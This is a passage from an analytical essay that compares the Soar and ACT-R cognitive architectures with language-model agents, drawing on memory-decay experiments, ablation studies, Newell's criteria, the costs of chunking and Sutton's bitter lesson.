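Soar also takes in new information, proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. The details are less alike:

| | Language agent in CoALA | Soar |
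|---|---|---|
| Proposals | The language model usually writes them | All matching rules propose operators in parallel |
| Evaluation | A rule of thumb, a learned value or another call to the model | Rules attach preferences |
| Selection | Highest score, weighted chance or majority vote | One fixed procedure for all tasks |
| Retrieval and reasoning | As many steps as needed within a cycle | Normally operators, each selected in its own cycle |
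| No acceptable choice | The program asks for new proposals | An impasse opens a substate |
| New skills | The agent changes its code, prompts or weights | Chunking can add a rule automatically |

The difference in the fifth row is the most important, because impasses let a Soar agent reason about its own indecision. Sumers and colleagues mention impasses only in a footnote, and CoALA does not require an agent to have them.

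### The language model as a rule system

CoALA also treats the language model as a probabilistic production system. A production rule can rewrite a text *X* as *X* followed by *Y*. A language model given *X* as its prompt assigns a probability to every possible *Y* and picks one at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a language model runs the thermostat from Newell and Simon's example. At 66° with the furnace off, it gives a 97% probability to turning the furnace on. The corresponding rule would turn it on every time, while the language model has a 95% chance of getting at least one of 100 independent decisions wrong. But the model could probably respond sensibly to a report that the furnace smells of gas, for which Newell and Simon wrote no rule.

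On this view, a prompting method is a sequence of productions. In self-critique, for example, the model appends an answer to the question, then a criticism, then a better answer. Ordinary code determines the order. Sumers and colleagues recommend using such code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for a weakness of the model, because code often fails in situations its programmer did not expect.

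The analogy is loose, since any program that turns text into text with some randomness would fit it. It also obscures how Soar works. Sumers and colleagues write that Soar applies the production that matches best, but in Soar only operators compete, not productions. A single output of a language model, unlike a Soar rule, may also draw on many pieces of knowledge that nobody can separate.

CoALA leaves open how to build a good agent. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) suggests copying the division of labour from models of particular abilities. One example is a planner with six modules, including separate modules for splitting up the task, proposing actions and checking for errors. Its design follows theories of the prefrontal cortex, and it did well on the Tower of Hanoi and PlanBench.

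### Memories that fade

Several agent memories borrow ACT-R's activation. The one in *Memory Bear AI* (2025) uses the base-level equation to decide what to forget, with a decay rate between 0.3 and 0.7. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a simpler formula:

*B* = ln(*n* + 1) − *d* × ln(*t* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of successful uses and *t* is the time since the last one. The full version adds a bonus for important memories. For Lena's phone extension, with *d* at 0.5 and no bonus, *B* falls from 1.04 to −0.68 in a minute, while in ACT-R it falls from 0.35 to −1.12. The program no longer has to store the time of every use, but the score doesn't reflect when the earlier uses happened. If two numbers were last used at the same moment today, one used three times today gets the same score as one used twice last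 year and once today.

These formulas are easy to add to an agent, so the important question is whether they help. The most careful test concerns a close relative of ACT-R's equation. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, built a memory that turns each turn of a conversation into short facts. Every fact starts with a weight of 1, which decays exponentially with the number of turns since its last use:

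*w* = *e*^(−*λt*)

For an ordinary fact, *λ* is 0.05, so the weight drops below 0.1 after 46 turns and the program moves the fact to an archive. Each retrieval resets the weight to 1 and makes it decay more slowly. A fact that the agent has retrieved ten times stays out of the archive for 206 turns.

The baseline searched the original transcript and had no facts or decay. Both systems used the same language model to answer 1,985 questions about the long artificial conversations in a benchmark called LoCoMo:

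| Questions | Memory with decay | Search of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| About time | 71.7% | 46.1% |
| Four usual categories together | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Fifth category, often with wordy answers | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| All five categories | 63.4% | 61.4% |

The overall lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The memory with decay also used 34% less retrieved text. Its best result comes from how the program handles dates rather than from decay. When someone says "two weekends ago", the program works out the date and stores it, while the baseline often just repeats the phrase.

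Edogun and colleagues also tested decay more directly, by letting the weights affect which facts the agent retrieves first. This made the answer available 5.3 percentage points less often. They conclude that decay is useful for controlling what the agent stores but not for ranking what it retrieves. The claim about storage is doubtful too, because the archive keeps every fact and the agent searches it for every question.

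The result does not refute ACT-R's equation. Anderson and Schooler found that an exponential curve did not fit how often words reappear in headlines, so a memory with ACT-R's slower long-term forgetting might rank facts better. But people also ask an assistant about something because it came up long ago, and LoCoMo's questions may not follow the pattern of headlines or email.

### Removing one part at a time

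In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how its performance changes. This tests a borrowed mechanism better than comparing the whole agent with another that differs in many ways.

In ACT-R, the current goal activates related facts. *SYNAPSE* (2026) describes an agent memory in which activation spreads for three steps through a network of linked memories. This activation makes up 30% of the retrieval score, while similarity of meaning makes up 50%. *HeLa-Mem* (2026) reports that removing spreading activation from a similar memory lowered the score on the LoCoMo benchmark from 34.74 to 32.19, with a drop of about 2 points on questions that require combining several facts. Removing forgetting made hardly any difference, perhaps because conversations of about 300 turns are too short to fill the memory.

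Other studies have removed different parts. *Multi-Layered Memory Architectures for LLM Agents* (2026) tests a system with separate layers for facts and episodes, and *MemCog* (2026) tests links between related memories. *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity* (2026) covers a memory that corrects itself through feedback and stores skills.

| Study | Part removed | Test | Drop in points |
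|---|---|---|---|
| *HeLa-Mem* | Spreading activation | LoCoMo | 2.55 |
| *HeLa-Mem* | Reflection on stored memories | LoCoMo | 4.87 |
| *Multi-Layered Memory Architectures for LLM Agents* | Layer for facts | LoCoMo | 2.7 |
| *Multi-Layered Memory Architectures for LLM Agents* | Consolidation of episodes | LoCoMo | 1.6 |
| *MemCog* | Links between memories | LoCoMo | 6.79 |
| *Rethinking Memory as Continuously Evolving Connectivity* | Correction through feedback | LoCoMo | 9.74 |

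The studies score answers differently, so the drops are only roughly comparable. All of the parts seem to help, but the two closest to ACT-R and Soar, spreading activation and the division between facts and episodes, help only a little. The smaller drops may not be real. When Edogun and colleagues repeated one of their comparisons a week later, accuracy had shifted by 4 points, and they advise against trusting smaller differences between separate runs.

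The result of an ablation also depends heavily on the test, so a single benchmark cannot show that a mechanism is useless. MemCog includes instructions that make the agent look for relevant memories without being asked. Removing them lowered the score by only 0.35 points on LoCoMo, where every question asks for a memory, but lowered recall by 14.63 points on a test of whether the agent brings up useful memories by itself. *T-Mem* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Cues that link a memory to a whole scene were among the least useful parts on LoCoMo and the most useful on LoCoMo-Plus, a version in which the question and the relevant memory may share few words.

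Removing a part can have side effects too. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), all versions of the agent use the same stored memories and differ only in which parts they can consult. Even in this well-controlled design, removing the topic index cut the text in the final prompt by three quarters. If accuracy falls after such a change, it is hard to tell whether the agent needed the index or just more text.

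### Training on an ACT-R model's decisions

LLM-ACTR instead trains a language model to imitate an ACT-R model. *Cognitive LLMs* (Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, 2024) starts with an ACT-R model of a factory manager who has to cut production time by 4 seconds. The manager can shorten either pre-assembly or assembly, and should choose the option that adds fewer defects. Rewards and penalties change the utilities of the model's 18 rules, so over about 16 trials it tends to progress from a novice's strategy to an expert's.

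The researchers recorded 2,012 of the ACT-R model's decisions. They then trained Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion weights, to predict whether the ACT-R model would choose pre-assembly or assembly. The table uses the same measure of misfit as the Centaur study, and lower is better.

| | Correct predictions | Misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 48% | 0.693 |
| Llama 2 without the training | 36% | 1.133 |
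| LLM-ACTR | 66% | 0.653 |

LLM-ACTR is more accurate than guessing, but its misfit corresponds to giving the correct choice a typical probability of only 52%. The untrained model is a weak baseline because, with only two options, always reversing its predictions would be right 64% of the time. A simple regression on the untrained model's internal activity also reached 64%, so adjusting the language model seems to have added very little.

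More importantly, the answers counted as correct were the ACT-R model's decisions. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can partly imitate an ACT-R model, but not that it makes better decisions about factories or resembles human managers more closely. A fairer test of ACT-R's contribution would train a second copy of Llama 2 on decisions from a simple program without ACT-R's mechanisms, then compare both copies on real managers' choices.

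The main version also learned only from the decisions, although the ACT-R model records every rule and retrieval that leads up to them. In a preliminary experiment, Wu and colleagues combined 240 full records with the language model's internal activity to predict both the choice and the strategy. The records did not improve accuracy significantly, so there is no evidence yet that ACT-R's reasoning steps helped the language model. A better method might still make use of the records, which were awkward to work with because they differed in length.

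### What reappeared and what is missing

Many builders of language agents have arrived at similar mechanisms without trying to copy an architecture. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, with eight general frameworks for language agents and 42 more specialized systems. They fixed their list of systems on 26 July 2026.

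Names such as "memory" or "planning" can refer to very different things, so Fan and Lan broke each mechanism down into seven aspects, including what triggers it, what it changes, what happens when it fails and what the system learns. They then gave each match two separate ratings:

- The first rating describes the relationship. The newer system may cite the architecture as its source, have a corresponding structure, solve the same problem in a different way, or merely look similar with no sign of borrowing.
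- The second runs from 0 to 4 and describes how fully the newer system implements the mechanism. A shared label gets 0. A mechanism that acts automatically gets 3, and one that also improves with experience gets 4.

For nine of the ten architectures, at least one newer system reached level 3 or 4. But only one of the 19 matches in Fan and Lan's detailed list has a documented source, an architecture built around beliefs, desires and intentions. In 13 of the 19, the newer system solves a similar problem in a different way. For example, ACT-R calculates the activation of a fact from its past use, while some newer agents learn from results when to store, retrieve or discard a fact.

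Fan and Lan call this independent convergence, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. The ratings can show that a system's builders did not acknowledge an influence, but they cannot rule one out. An engineer may have learned about episodic memory in a cognitive psychology course, for example, and never cite Soar.

What the newer systems mostly lack are combinations of mechanisms. Fan and Lan found five that no system on their list had:

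- a memory in which activation, retrieval time, usefulness for action and the cost of storage together determine what the agent retrieves;
- an impasse that identifies the kind of failure, opens an isolated workspace, returns a result and leaves behind a learned rule;
- competition between pieces of information for a small shared workspace, in which the agent learns from the results what to admit;
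- lasting intentions, with explicit conditions for reconsidering them and the authority to change methods without changing the goal;
- a single estimate of uncertainty that determines how much effort to spend, when to interrupt and when to stop.

The second combination comes from Soar, and its parts already exist in separate systems. PALADIN classifies errors in using tools and chooses a way to recover. Shepherd can return to an earlier point and try again on a separate branch. Reflexion learns from failed attempts.

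Suppose an agent cannot open a file because another program is using it. The agent copies the file, finishes its work, and notes that copying files solves access problems. The next time, the file is inaccessible because the user lacks permission, so the note is bad advice. Soar's chunking would record the facts the solution depended on, including that another program was using the file, provided the agent's reasoning had tested them. STARS, which is not on Fan and Lan's list, already combines a language model with chunking because it runs inside Soar.

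Fan and Lan acknowledge the limits of their review. One person assigned the ratings, so nobody knows how often a second, independent reader would agree. The paper is also inconsistent about AIOS, a system for scheduling agents' resources. It gives AIOS as an example of mere similarity to an older architecture but later rates the same match as a different solution to the same problem. Each architecture's rating reflects the best system Fan and Lan found, not how common the mechanism is.

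A combination may also be missing because nobody needs it. Fan and Lan propose the five as hypotheses to test and do not claim that any of them would improve an agent. Their original list had a sixth, a way of choosing, checking and repairing learned skills, which they removed after finding that a system called GraSP already had it. The field is changing fast, so some of the other five may soon be built too.

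### Who deserves the credit?

The convergence could mean that the architectures' designers were right. If engineers with different aims keep adding long-term memories, a limited workspace and a decision cycle, perhaps any capable agent needs them. Newell and his colleagues identified these parts decades before anyone built agents around language models.

This argument works better for the general layout than for the details. A language model can read only so much text at once, so an agent with a long history must store it elsewhere, and any competent programmer would think of making that store searchable. The distinctive parts of ACT-R and Soar have much less support. Decay made retrieval worse in Edogun and colleagues' test, spreading activation helped slightly, and most language agents don't use impasses or chunking.

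Another possibility is that an agent's abilities come from the trained network and the structure around it is replaceable. Planning provides some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues' example of a planner needs six modules, but they describe reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 as having just one. Training alone also accounts for the progress on renamed blocks problems between GPT-4 and o1-preview. Sumers and colleagues themselves imagine a future model that keeps its entire history in a very long prompt and simulates the other parts of CoALA in its reasoning, perhaps without writing that reasoning out.

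I think the second view explains more of the progress so far, because the architectures had memories and decision cycles for decades without acquiring the broad abilities that language models have. But the structure is still useful. A program without a memory store cannot recall information that it isn't shown again, and the checks in STARS made a large difference without changing the language model.

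The best way to separate the two views is to vary the network and the structure independently. Suppose an older model scores 20% alone and 50% with a Soar-like control system, while a newer one scores 70% alone and 75% with it. The benefit of the structure would have shrunk from 30 points to 5, suggesting that it mostly made up for a weak network. If the benefit stayed large as models improved, especially on tasks that are still hard for them, the case for the architectures would be much stronger.

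Such an experiment would also need a simpler alternative for comparison, with the same tools, amount of text and computing budget. Beating an agent with no memory shows only that memory is useful. The experiment would support ACT-R only if its activation equation beat an ordinary search of the same notes. It would support Soar only if the full sequence from impasse to learned rule prevented more repeated failures than the same parts used separately, without causing new failures through rules that are too general.

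A network that needs no outside structure could still have learned a similar structure internally. Sumers and colleagues suggest that CoALA might then help researchers look for the corresponding circuits. If they found a separate working memory and a cycle of proposing and selecting actions inside the network, the architectures' design would have been right, even though nobody had to build it by hand.

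## The argument over open-ended tasks

Newell wanted people to judge a theory of the mind by everything a mind has to do. He listed 13 criteria in 1980 and revised them slightly in 1990. Centaur's builders and critics later disagreed about how many of them it meets. The designers of ACT-R and Soar have also graded their own architectures on the criteria.

### Two self-assessments

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere reduced the list to 12 criteria and used them to grade ACT-R and "classical connectionism", the fairly simple neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s. They also suggested how to test a theory on the criteria. A test of language, for example, could have a system read a passage and answer questions about it.

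| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining diverse knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
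| Development in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Fit with the brain | Best | Worse |

Each column has one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst", so the grades show where each theory is strong or weak but can't be added up to show which is ahead. The networks' grades are also long out of date, because language models can easily pass the reading test and draw on far more knowledge than any network of 2003.

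Anderson and Lebiere blamed the networks' weaknesses on a failure to recognize a symbolic level of thought. Supporters of the networks replied in *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere* that they did recognize such a level, but did not think the principles of thought belonged there. They regarded symbolic models as approximations, which would improve as their builders borrowed more ideas from networks. In *Poppering the Newell Test*, Taatgen (2004) argued that the test rewards a theory for the number of areas it covers, but does little to rule out theories that make false predictions.

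In 2022 Laird graded Soar on nine of Newell's criteria and six others:

- He gave a "yes" for flexible behaviour, pursuing goals, real-time operation, complex environments, symbolic reasoning, reasoning with images and space, using diverse knowledge, and reasoning about the past and future.
- He gave a "partial" for language, learning from experience, belonging to a social community, reasoning about its own reasoning, and emotion.
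- He gave a "no" for a sense of self and for common sense.

That makes eight, five and two. Laird refers to 16 items, but his numbering skips number 8, so there are only 15. Newell had given learning a "yes" in 1990, but Laird was stricter. He reasoned that programmers have to design an agent with learning in mind, and that Soar lacks some kinds of learning, such as forming new perceptual categories.

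After forty years of working with Soar, Laird feels that something essential is missing, though he writes that an optimist would say it is well past the halfway point. He acknowledges that a harsher evaluation would lower many of the "yes" grades to "partial", because a few working examples do not prove a general ability. He most misses an ability to "bootstrap", meaning that an agent would start with the architecture and some innate knowledge and make itself capable across a wide range of tasks. Even Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance.

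Laird does see some progress. Steven Jones has developed IBMEA, a general set of rules that lets a Soar agent learn the effects of actions from its episodic memory and use them to plan. Still, an open-ended task requires an agent to equip itself, and most of the "yes" grades describe what an agent can do after someone has equipped it.

### Eighty-four architectures

Soar's limits may not be peculiar to it, since a much broader survey found similar ones. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) examined 84 architectures, 49 of them still in development, and more than 900 projects that used them. It included only architectures that had been implemented and applied to at least one practical task.

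None of the 84 architectures in the survey came close to covering even its limited set of abilities. Nineteen could not learn, although some of these only simulate the performance of trained people and do not need to. Almost half had no vision. About a third could monitor or reason about their own thinking, and seven had creative abilities, such as composing music.

These counts are generous because Kotseruba and Tsotsos credited an architecture with an ability if any agent built with it had shown that ability. The abilities may never have existed together in one agent. For most architectures, researchers built a separate model or knowledge base for each new task, and nothing carried over between tasks. SPA, one of the few exceptions, performed eight unrelated tasks without a reset. But SPA is a network of simulated neurons, so it offers little support for the claim that general intelligence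 requires hand-written rules.

The survey also shows why progress was hard to measure. More than a third of the projects reproduced psychological experiments, but different architectures rarely attempted the same one. Several modeled the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but they used different human data. From the early 1990s to 2017, researchers kept calling for tests in more varied and realistic environments. The survey predates modern language models, so it cannot show what these architectures could do with one attached.

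### Who supplies the knowledge?

The oldest argument against cognitive architectures is that people have to write down what the agent knows. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, a symbolic architecture takes a lot of work to fill with knowledge but is then fully functional, while a neural network is easier to design but has to be trained before it is useful. For an open-ended task, nobody knows in advance which knowledge the agent will need.

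The largest attempt to write down everyday knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team spent more than a thousand person-years entering tens of millions of statements. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but this never happened on the scale he had in mind. Cyc is a knowledge base, not a cognitive architecture, so its history is weak evidence about Soar's decision cycle or learning, though it suggests that entering more knowledge by hand would not have given Soar common sense.

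Storage capacity is probably not the obstacle. An early estimate cited by Kotseruba and Tsotsos put human long-term memory at about 100,000 concepts, although newer estimates of the brain's capacity are orders of magnitude higher. Soar has held tens of millions of items and still responded in real time. But a large memory helps a system in an unfamiliar kitchen only if it holds knowledge relevant to the task, which dictionary definitions don't provide.

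Language models offer the best answer to this argument. The STARS agent could query GPT-3 about where things belong in a kitchen, so nobody had to write rules for this. An agent can do the same in any of the many domains that people have written about.

The agent still has to ask the language model the right question. STARS asked for a goal for each object because its programmers designed it to. If the milk in the refrigerator keeps going sour because the door does not close properly, an agent that only asks where things belong will keep putting the milk back. A language model may well suggest checking the door, but only if the agent describes the problem to it.

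This answer also changes the architecture's role. If a neural network supplies the agent's broad knowledge, the architecture checks the network's suggestions, stores what worked and learns from a single lesson. This is useful, but it is much less than Newell hoped for, and it means the architecture is no longer an alternative to neural networks.

### What a symbol refers to

A Soar rule can test whether two symbols are the same, but it has no other access to what they mean. In Laird's example, the spatial system reports that object o45 has colour g34. A rule can use g34 correctly for years, but only the software that processes the camera image connects g34 to red objects. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

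Robot builders have often simplified the world their robots had to deal with. In their survey, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found robots that looked for a red ball or a soda can, and a Soar project that put printed barcodes on objects to make them easier to recognize. Another team had its robot practise grasping on soft toys. Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised that very few architectures used deep learning for vision, since it was already successful elsewhere.

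The obvious solution is to use a neural network for vision. Soar makes this fairly easy because it keeps images and spatial data separate from working memory, so a builder can replace the vision software without rewriting the rules. This may be all the agent needs if the task involves only familiar kinds of objects.

An open-ended task can require distinctions that nobody planned for. The STARS agent could not tell a clean mug from a dirty one because its perception system did not detect the difference. Practice would not have helped, because chunking builds a rule's conditions from the contents of working memory. A programmer could add a detector for dirty mugs, but the next kitchen might require the agent to recognize a cracked plate or spoiled milk.

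A language model that accepts images makes grounding less of a problem. The agent can ask it whether a mug has coffee stains, and nobody has to train a special detector first. Training on images also weakens the objection that language models have a grounding problem too, which is based on the fact that a model trained only on text has learned how words relate to other words.

The more important difference is how the two systems learn. If a network makes a mistake on a task, training can change both the features it extracts from the image and the actions it chooses. In a Soar agent with a separate vision network, a mistake normally changes only the rules or their values, so practicing the task does not improve the agent's vision. A builder could also use the error to train the vision network, but Soar has no general mechanism for this.

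### When learning slows an agent down

Learned rules save an agent from repeating its reasoning, but each rule also takes time to match. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, found that the cost could exceed the saving. ("Chunks" in the title means Soar's learned rules.) They compared eight tasks before and after learning:

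| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in actions | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 10.3 times |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 times | 5.2 times |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Farmer crossing a river | 14 | 11.1 times | 5.0 times |
| Sliding-tile puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 0.99 times |
| Finding a path on a grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 0.85 times |
| Placing two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 0.32 times |
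| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 0.25 times |

A speed-up below 1 means the agent became slower. In the magic square task, five learned rules made the agent take four times as long, even though it needed far fewer actions.

The grid task shows how this happens. Each point on the grid connects to four others, and the agent has found a path of four steps to its destination. Chunking produces a rule that reads roughly like this:

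> If the current point connects to the destination through a second, third and fourth point, in that order, prefer moving to the second point.

Soar has to find every way in which a rule's conditions can match, and it cannot use rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones. Four points could be the second one, and each of them has four neighbours, so the number of partial matches goes from 4 to 16, 64 and 256. That makes 340 in a single step, compared with 4 per step when the agent solved the problem without the rule. For a path of *p* steps, the total is

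(4^(*p*+1) − 4) / 3

With ten steps, the agent would have to consider about 1.4 million partial matches.

Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting how programmers can describe the world. A point now has one neighbour above, one below, one to the left and one to the right, instead of four connections of the same kind. The learned rule then describes a specific route, such as up, right, up, right, and matching it takes only four partial matches.

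However, the new rule covers only routes of that shape, so the agent needs 25 such rules to cover as many cases as the original did. Together they still need only 100 partial matches instead of 340. For ten steps, 121 rules would need 1,210 instead of 1.4 million.

The restriction worked on the sliding-tile puzzle. Learning increased the run time from 28.7 seconds to 34.6 in the original version, but reduced it from 26.7 seconds to 8.9 in the restricted version. However, the agent had to learn 86 rules instead of 11, and the researchers chose the additional practice problems by hand. An agent on an unfamiliar task may not get that much practice.

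Tambe and colleagues also considered other remedies:

- Soar could test a rule's conditions in a better order. The best possible order reduced the extra cost per action by a factor of two to three in the four slow tasks, but finding it could take up to an hour for a single rule.
- Soar could discard rules that cost more than they save. This would require a fixed procedure for judging rules, and the procedure would not know enough to judge correctly in every situation.
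- Soar could stop matching after a time limit. The limit might then block a rule that controls an important device just when the agent needs it.
- A person could find and remove the expensive rules, but then the agent would not be autonomous.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* considers a weaker guarantee, that using a rule should never take more computation than the problem solving that produced it. Earlier methods for making learned rules more efficient could not guarantee even that.

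The problem was fairly rare, as the researchers found only four slow tasks among several dozen in Soar's history. Soar's later success with millions of items in memory also helps its defenders, but it does not quite answer the objection, because the slowdowns came from individual rules that were slow to match, not from the number of rules. A programmer who notices such a rule can rewrite the task, but an agent that invents its own descriptions of new tasks would have to avoid the problem by itself.

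Training a neural network does not normally make it slower to run, because the network performs the same calculations whatever its weights are. Language agents have a related problem, though. The more notes an agent adds to its prompt, the more text the model has to process at every step, so it too has to be selective about which notes it uses.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) suggests that the architectures would lose to more general methods even if researchers solved all of these problems. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if it were fixed, so they build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but progress later stalls, and a more general method that can use the additional computing power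 overtakes theirs.

His first example is the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

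Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He argues that designers should build in only general methods for discovering things, not their own ideas about space, objects or other agents.

It is unclear how much of Sutton's argument applies to Soar. The argument clearly covers hand-written rules about aircraft or algebra and, to some extent, a built-in system for spatial reasoning. But look-ahead is a form of search, and chunking and reinforcement learning are forms of learning, so a defender could reasonably say that Soar's core consists of the general methods Sutton recommends.

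With a thousand times more computing power, Soar could look further ahead and match more rules, which would help with chess or block towers. But chunking would still learn much the same rule from the same experience, and reinforcement learning would still adjust only the values of existing rules. Soar has no process that turns a huge amount of data and computing into broad knowledge of the world, as training a large network does. Sutton's argument seems right on this point, and it applies to ACT-R too.

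One reply is that successful networks also have built-in structure. Sutton himself mentions convolution, which makes a vision network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. Transformers have a fixed arrangement of layers, and language agents have memory stores and control code. These examples show that some structure is useful, but not that Soar's structure is the right one. The structures that have lasted in networks are mostly those that make the networks easier to train on more data.

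Another reply is that Sutton's examples have clear measures of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly. Open-ended tasks often lack such a measure, which makes it harder to turn computing power into progress. This reply was better in 2019 than it is now, because language models have since become useful on a wide range of tasks that nobody specified during training.

Recent results in competition mathematics also fit Sutton's pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that combined neural networks with formal proof and a symbolic geometry program, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, a version of its Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard working entirely in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. Such checkers are still valuable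 for confirming that an answer is right.

### Unequal resources

The comparison is unfair because far more money has gone into neural networks, and nobody knows what a cognitive architecture could do with as much. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, very few architectures have been developed outside universities. The average project in their survey was about 15 years old, and only a third made their software available. Laird credits dozens of researchers with contributing to Soar over four decades. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

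But neural networks attract more funding partly because they perform better. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two consumer graphics cards to train AlexNet, the network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning for vision. Investors could then see that larger networks trained on more data did better. Researchers working on cognitive architectures had no similar trend to show, partly because they rarely tested their systems on the same tasks.

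It is also unclear what more funding for Soar would have achieved. More programmers could have written more rules, but judging by Cyc, this would not have been enough. The money might have been better spent on the kinds of learning that Laird lists as missing, such as learning new perceptual categories and predicting what will happen next. Neural networks do these things well, so a better-funded project might have ended up as a hybrid.

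### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Those who expect the most from neural networks point out that the networks have improved predictably. In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains had continued over many orders of magnitude. On this view, there is little reason to design a mind by hand. But under a logarithmic relationship, each further gain costs several times as much as the last, so the argument holds only if computing keeps getting cheaper or investors keep paying.

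Sutton, whose essay people often cite in support of language models, does not think they are the right approach. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate people instead of pursuing goals and do not keep learning from their own experience. He expected systems that learn directly from experience to overtake language models. He has proposed an architecture called OaK, in which an agent continually learns new skills and learns to predict their results. Unlike a typical Soar agent, an OaK agent is supposed to start without any knowledge of a particular domain.

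Yann LeCun shares some of these doubts. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He does not expect models trained mainly on text to do this. The design he published in 2022 has separate modules for perception, short-term memory, action and a model of the world. It looks a lot like a cognitive architecture, but its modules are neural networks whose knowledge is mostly learned.

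Gary Marcus, who ran the 1998 test of networks on even and odd numbers, argues for hybrids because he thinks networks generalize unreliably without explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he cited the success of language models that write and run code as support for his view, since the code is symbolic. Their success gives some support to hybrids, but not to hand-written rules about the world, because the networks learned to write the code themselves.

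In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey predates most of the recent progress, and respondents may have disagreed about what counts as a current approach. A language model that reasons at length, runs code and keeps notes already involves much more than a larger network.

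Among architecture researchers, Laird's group has moved towards hybrids because language models have the everyday knowledge that Soar lacks. Orr and colleagues defend architectures mainly as scientific theories, a defence that would still hold if every useful agent turned out to be a neural network.

Those who favour hybrids disagree about which part should control the agent. In STARS, Soar selects the actions and queries the language model when it lacks knowledge. In most language agents, the model selects the actions and calls other programs as tools. Putting Soar in control makes the agent's decisions easier to inspect, but limits the agent to options that its rules can represent. A language model can represent almost any option that people can describe, which matters more when nobody has specified the task, but its choices are harder to explain.
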